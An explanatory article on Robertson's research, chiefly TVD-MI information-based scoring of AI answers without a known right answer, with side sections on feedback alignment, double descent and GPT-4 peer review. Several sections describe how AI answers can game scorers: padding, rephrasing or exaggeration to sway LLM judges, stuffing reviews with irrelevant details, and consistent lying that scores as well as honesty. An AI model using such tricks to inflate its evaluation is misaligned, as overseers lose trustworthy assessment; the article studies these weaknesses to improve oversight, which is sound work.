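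Other researchers are abandoning fixed feedback. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied a variant that sends the output error straight to every layer. They argue that a fixed matrix can't represent the complicated processing between a layer and the output, and they replace it with a small network that learns during training. On CIFAR-10 images, with a 32-layer network and separate feedback throughout, this raised accuracy from 60.6% to 81.5%, compared with 92.2% for backpropagation. The conservation law is still a result about the original method, but the best-performing versions now use learned feedback.

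### Double descent

Robertson also co-wrote *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), which uses ordinary linear regression to explain the peak in test error seen in double descent. In this pattern, error on new data rises as a model becomes just able to fit its training data, then falls again as the model grows further. The later fall was puzzling because statisticians traditionally expected a model with too many adjustable parameters to memorize its training data and do badly on new data. Robertson was third of eight authors on the 2023 version and second of nine on the version published in the ICLR conference's blog track in 2024.

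They split the training data into independent directions of variation. The part of the prediction error that causes the peak is a sum over these directions:

Σ (1/σᵣ) · (x·vᵣ) · (uᵣ·E)

Each factor is one of the three causes. σᵣ measures how much the training data vary in direction r, so 1/σᵣ is huge when they barely vary. x·vᵣ measures how far the new example extends in that direction. Even the best possible model would make some errors on the training data, and uᵣ·E measures how much those errors line up with direction r. When all three factors are large, the model has learned a wrong slope from almost no variation and must extrapolate far in that direction.

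Very small variation is most likely when the number of examples equals the number of parameters. With fewer examples, some directions have no variation and the regression does not use them. With many more, every direction has enough variation to estimate a slope reliably. Schaeffer and colleagues removed each cause in turn on synthetic data and three real datasets (housing, diabetes and life expectancy), and the peak disappeared each time. The errors needn't be random noise, since a straight-line model fitted to a perfectly regular curve makes errors that can produce the same peak.

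The effect has since become somewhat less mysterious and less pressing in practice. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because common training practices suppress it, but it did prompt researchers to rethink basic theory. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to about three decades before its rediscovery in 2019 and demonstrates it in a linear model, the kind Schaeffer's group had used to explain it.

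## Scoring AI answers when the right answer is unknown

Robertson's 2023 pilot study, *GPT4 is Slightly Helpful for Peer-Review Assistance*, tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could review a scientific paper as helpfully as a person. Robertson recruited ten researchers who each wanted comments on their own paper. They reviewed one another's papers, and GPT-4 reviewed all but one, whose author declined. The participants then rated the reviews they had received on a scale from 1 (not at all helpful) to 5 (extremely helpful).

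GPT-4 averaged 3 and the human reviewers 3.1, with 95% margins of 0.96 and 0.57. The sample is so small that it could easily miss a difference of half a point in either direction. Several participants also recognized GPT-4's review. Robertson scored missing reviews as 1, so the averages partly reflect whether reviewers submitted one.

He also tested GPT-4 as a reviewer by planting errors in 20 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. When he rewrote an abstract to deny one of the paper's key claims, a version of GPT-4 that reads short passages flagged the problem 70% of the time, and a version that reads long ones flagged it 35% of the time. When he made one random sentence unprofessional, they flagged it 60% and 5% of the time, respectively. An author could therefore find a review moderately helpful even if the reviewer would have missed a contradiction in the abstract.

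Human ratings are also slow, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers. These judges are easy to sway. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tried to raise answers' scores without adding content, for instance by appending filler sentences, rephrasing the text or making its claims more extreme. This worked in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the judge, even though the judges had a reference answer for comparison. Someone who needs a review of a new scientific paper usually has no reference answer.

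Economists had already studied a similar problem with people. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, a person's pay depends on how their report relates to other people's reports on the same thing. Robertson discussed the idea in his pilot study and worked on it in a 2024 workshop paper with Hannah Cha, Andrew Sheha and Koyejo, *Implementability of Information Elicitation Mechanisms with Pre-Trained Language Models*. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the paper with code from a related course project that scores language models' answers by the information they share.

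### Measuring what two reports share

Suppose two AI systems review the same paper without seeing each other's work. If both have read it, their reviews should have details in common that reviews of different papers lack. Robertson and Koyejo measure this overlap with TVD-MI, short for total variation distance mutual information:

½ Σ |P(x,y) − P(x)P(y)|

Here P(x,y) is the probability of getting reports x and y on the same task, P(x)P(y) is the probability of getting them on two unrelated tasks, and the sum runs over all possible pairs. In practical terms, TVD-MI measures how well a test can tell whether two reports come from the same source. It is the largest difference any test can achieve between the share of same-source pairs it correctly classifies as same-source and the share of unrelated pairs it wrongly classifies that way.

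For example, suppose two observers report the result of a fair coin toss. If they always agree, the best test of whether two reports concern the same toss is whether they match. All pairs from the same toss match, and so do half of the pairs from different tosses, so the score is 1 − ½ = ½. If one observer's report is flipped a quarter of the time, only 75% of pairs from the same toss match, and the score drops to ¼. An observer who always says "heads" scores 0, because a match is then equally likely whether or not the reports concern the same toss.

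Garbling a report can't raise the exact score. Anyone with the original reports could garble them and then apply any test that works on garbled reports, so no such test can beat the best test on the originals. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which covers only changes made without looking again at the source or the other report. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that it doesn't cover an AI system that goes back to the paper it is reviewing and stuffs its review with irrelevant details. Those details add information, so the score may rise while the review gets worse.

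Total variation suits language models because a yes/no test is enough to reach its exact value, which isn't true of other measures in its family. An overseer can ask a model whether two answers seem to share a source. A poor model will underestimate the overlap, provided there are enough comparisons to measure its yes rates accurately.

Robertson and Koyejo also prove a limit on how much shared information an overseer can certify from a finite sample without assuming anything about how the reports are distributed. After N samples, a reliable lower bound will rarely exceed a ceiling that depends on M = 2kN², where a larger k makes exceptions rarer. For Shannon mutual information, the standard measure, the ceiling is log M. Certifying another 20 bits therefore takes about a thousand times as many samples, and two long reviews could share far more than 20 bits. For TVD-MI, the ceiling is 1 −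 1/M, barely below the highest possible score. The theorem is a good reason to avoid Shannon information here, but a language model may still estimate TVD-MI poorly.

### Ten tasks with known bad answers

To test the method, Robertson and Koyejo needed answers they already knew to be good or bad. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, do two translation tasks, seven summarization tasks and one peer review task that used papers submitted to the ICLR conference. It did each task under about 30 sets of instructions, which they call agents. The "good faith" agents had to be accurate or change only the style. The "problematic" agents had to distort the content, for example by altering numbers or hinting at a conspiracy, or make little effort.

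GPT-4o-mini also scored the answers. As the TVD-MI critic, it rated the evidence that two answers came from the same source. As an LLM judge, it picked the better answer, with or without the source text. Two alternative methods used word probabilities from Meta's Llama 3.3. The first estimated Shannon information, and the second, GPPM, added up how predictable each answer was from the other.

Robertson and Koyejo compared the methods by Cohen's d, the gap between the average scores of good-faith and problematic agents divided by the typical spread of the scores. They had set 0.5 as the pass mark in advance. A negative value means that the method preferred the bad answers. These are the results for five of the ten tasks:

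| Task (source length : answer length) | TVD-MI | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating books (1.3:1) | 1.97 | 2.62 | 0.28 |
| Summarizing medical papers (6.7:1) | 6.53 | 8.14 | 3.25 |
| Summarizing Reddit stories (16.1:1) | 7.24 | 2.70 | 0.05 |
| One-sentence news summaries (18.5:1) | 6.69 | 3.39 | −0.28 |
| Reviewing ICLR papers (20.2:1) | 1.82 | 0.26 | −1.69 |

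TVD-MI and the two other information measures passed in all ten tasks, and TVD-MI had the highest average, 5.2. The judge without the source passed in four. With the source, it passed in eight of the nine tasks where it was tested and beat TVD-MI in two. The case for TVD-MI is therefore strongest when the judge can't see the source or, as in peer review, can't make good use of it.

The split between good and bad answers was partly a matter of opinion. A translation in words a child could understand counted as low effort, while a review that praised a paper lavishly and said little about its limitations counted as good faith. Robertson and Koyejo also first planned to use four categories, but merged them into two after exploring the data. They predicted that detection would get steadily worse as answers got shorter relative to the source, but it was best when the source was about ten times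 as long as the answer. They suggest that translations are too alike to tell apart and very short answers are too noisy, though ten tasks is a small number for fitting a curve.

The paper's most striking example comes from news summaries. The judge without the source scored summaries with invented hints of conspiracy at 0.777 and summaries written by people at 0.117. TVD-MI hardly separated the two, scoring the conspiracies at 0.623 and the human summaries at 0.636. In peer review, TVD-MI scored real human reviews at 0.818, below the 0.893 for reviews with deliberately altered results. Nearly all the answers in the comparison came from GPT-4o-mini, so a person's answers probably had less in common with the rest than those from a dishonest copy of the model.

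### Claims of unique resistance and tenfold robustness

Robertson makes two larger claims in his public summary of this work. He says he and Koyejo proved that f-mutual information measures, the family that includes TVD-MI and Shannon information, "uniquely resist gaming". He also says their methods are 10 to 100 times more robust to manipulation than current LLM judges. Both claims appeared in the first version of the paper, from August 2025.

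That version had a theorem that, under certain conditions on how payments depend on probabilities, only measures in this family stop an agent from gaining by garbling its report. The theorem would not have singled out TVD-MI. Robertson and Koyejo published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, with "AI-Based" instead of "LLM-Based" in the subtitle. It has no uniqueness theorem, and its main theoretical result is now the upper limit on what can be certified from a finite sample.

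The robustness figure has a different problem, because it relies on a percentage change from a baseline near zero, which means very little. In the first version, Robertson and Koyejo altered the Reddit summaries in four ways, such as changing the case of letters and adding padding. At worst, TVD-MI lost 31% of its effect size and the judge without the source lost 2,157%, about 70 times as much. But that judge's effect size was only 0.05 to begin with, so it could hardly tell good summaries from bad ones even before the changes. Padding appeared to improve the same judge by 786%. The judge with the source lost 29% on average, compared with 21% for TVD-MI. GPPM lost only 5% despite using unbounded log-probabilities, which does not fit well with the theory that bounded measures hold up best.

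In the final version, TVD-MI lost more of its effect size under attack than the judges did. It still had the best AUC, which here is the chance that two faithful answers get a higher score than a faithful answer paired with a problematic one. Guessing gives 0.5. The blog post *We Let an LLM Design Its Own Evaluation of 50 Other LLMs* (Robertson, 2026) reports about 0.70 to 0.77 for the information-based methods under attack and near 0.50 for preference judges. That is a useful advantage, but it doesn't support a claim that the methods are ten times more robust.

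### Ability minus difficulty

Comparing every answer with every other is expensive. Thirty agents make 435 pairs on each item, so 200 items require 87,000 comparisons. Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, borrowed a shortcut from educational testing called item response theory, which predicts how a student will do on a question from the student's ability and the question's difficulty. He averaged each agent's TVD-MI scores against all the others on an item and modeled the average as

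score = ability − difficulty

School tests usually need a logistic curve on top of this, because the model predicts the probability of a right answer and a straight line could go above 1. Robertson argues that TVD-MI scores don't need the curve, because each score is already a difference between two rates, and averaging such differences keeps any additive pattern they have. He only has to keep the predictions between −1 and 1.

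If the formula is right, the gap between two agents' scores is the same on every item. If one agent scores 0.6 on an easy item and 0.4 on a hard one, an agent that scores 0.3 on the easy item should score 0.1 on the hard one. Across three tasks, the median departure from this pattern was 0.08 to 0.15 on the raw scores and 0.44 to 0.59 after a logistic transformation. This comparison favors the raw scores, because the transformation also stretches the scale, at least twofold if the scores are first rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. Predicting scores that weren't used to fit the model is a fairer test. On medical summaries, the typical prediction errors were 0.121 without the transformation and 0.123 with it, so the transformation is unnecessary but does little harm.

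The model's typical error on medical summaries was 0.117 with 33% of the agents' scores and 0.111 with 80%. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Robertson calls this a threefold saving, though going from 80% to 33% is closer to 2.4-fold. The saving in comparisons may be smaller still, because if each score is an average over all the other agents, a random third of the scores requires more than half of the comparisons. In peer review, the ranking was poor at telling faithful agents from problematic ones, with an AUC of 0.65, so needing fewer scores wouldn't help much there.

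### Informative but wrong

TVD-MI rewards whatever two reports have in common, including a shared writing style or a shared mistake. In an example from his blog post, Robertson asked 50 agents, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, to work out how long a journal takes to reach a decision after a paper's third review. Of the 36 that finished, 31 counted from the third review and got a median of 45.3 days. The other five mistakenly counted from the first review and got about 69 days. If the 31 had made that mistake instead, they would have agreed with each other just as well. Robertson concedes this and calls the method a check on whether agents converge, to be used alongside the true answer when it is available.

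Part of the remedy may be to discount agreement that has a known cause. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) conditions TVD-MI on a further signal, Z. If two annotators copied a chatbot and Z is the chatbot's answer, their agreement adds nothing to their scores. But an overseer can only discount an influence that somebody has identified and recorded, which would be hard to do for a bias common to all large language models.

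Another difficulty is that a consistent liar can score as well as an honest observer. An observer who always reports the wrong side of the coin also scores ½, because the best test then checks for mismatches. If the overseer commits in advance to a test that checks for matches, the liar's score falls to −½. Robertson worked through this case in 2026, and it suggests that an overseer who decides in advance what counts as agreement can be safer than one who keeps looking for the best test.

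The guarantee against garbling also applies only to the exact score, but in practice people use an estimate. Xu and colleagues show that if the estimate is always within ε of the exact score, manipulation can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. The estimate must be that accurate on manipulated answers too, including ones unlike anything the critic has seen. Small samples create further errors. In Robertson's journal experiment, the average score was 0.140, and it was still 0.130 after the answers were shuffled to remove any real connection between them.

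Xu and colleagues also ran the most useful outside test of TVD-MI so far, on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. None of their 30 attempts at manipulation significantly raised its score, while LLM judges did far worse. But in 15 of the 37 tests where they removed or corrupted information, the score didn't significantly fall. On one set of conference reviews, it didn't detect verdicts reversed from "accept" to "reject". This makes sense, since a reversed review is still plainly about the same paper. TVD-MI scores also correlated only weakly with human ratings, at 0.04 to 0.29, compared with 0.26 to 0.63 for GPT-5-mini as a judge.

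A method that barely reacts to anything would also pass the manipulation tests, so the perfect record is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence comes from a variant by Xu and colleagues that splits the reference answer into separate statements and checks whether the candidate answer supports each one. It also passed all 30 manipulation tests, and it failed only 3 of the 37 tests with damaged answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to manipulate as a judge but not as the critic in this kind of scoring, which is good evidence that the question a model is asked matters as well as the model. The idea behind TVD-MI holds up better than Robertson and Koyejo's way of applying it to whole answers.

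*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues including Robertson and Koyejo, sets out a way to decide which claims an AI evaluation can support. For instance, a high score on math problems is better evidence that a model can solve similar problems than that it can reason in general.

### Replacing the peers with repeated runs

In September 2026, Robertson proposed a way to do without the second system. A program can run the same AI system again on the same task, which is rarely possible with a person. Comparing the two runs directly would underestimate how much information the system's answers carry about the task. If each run misreports a fair coin flip a quarter of the time, one report carries about 0.19 bits of information about the flip but only about 0.05 bits about the other report.

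Robertson's simplest procedure avoids this by counting attempts. The system does the same task twice. If a critic decides that the two answers don't match, the system scores −1. If they do match, the system gets new, randomly chosen tasks until one of its answers matches the first, and its score is the number of new tasks minus 1. A system that reports the coin correctly always matches itself and then needs two new tosses on average, so its average score is 1. One that always says "heads" needs only one new toss and scores 0. If a quarter of the reports are flipped, the average score is ¼.

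He proves that the average payment equals the Pearson information the answers carry about the task. Pearson information belongs to the same family of measures as TVD-MI. A second procedure does the same for Shannon information. He checked the theorems in the proof language Lean. No language model has to estimate probabilities, but the critic still has to be consistent about which answers count as the same. If it treats two answers with different meanings as a match, it loses information.

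The number of runs is unpredictable, and a single score can be far off when the first answer was a rare one. The system's behavior also must not change between runs. Robertson reports no experiments, so it isn't clear how well this would work with long written answers, where it is difficult to decide what counts as a match. Reruns also can't correct a consistent error. A system that reports every coin toss backward still matches itself every time and gets the full score of 1.
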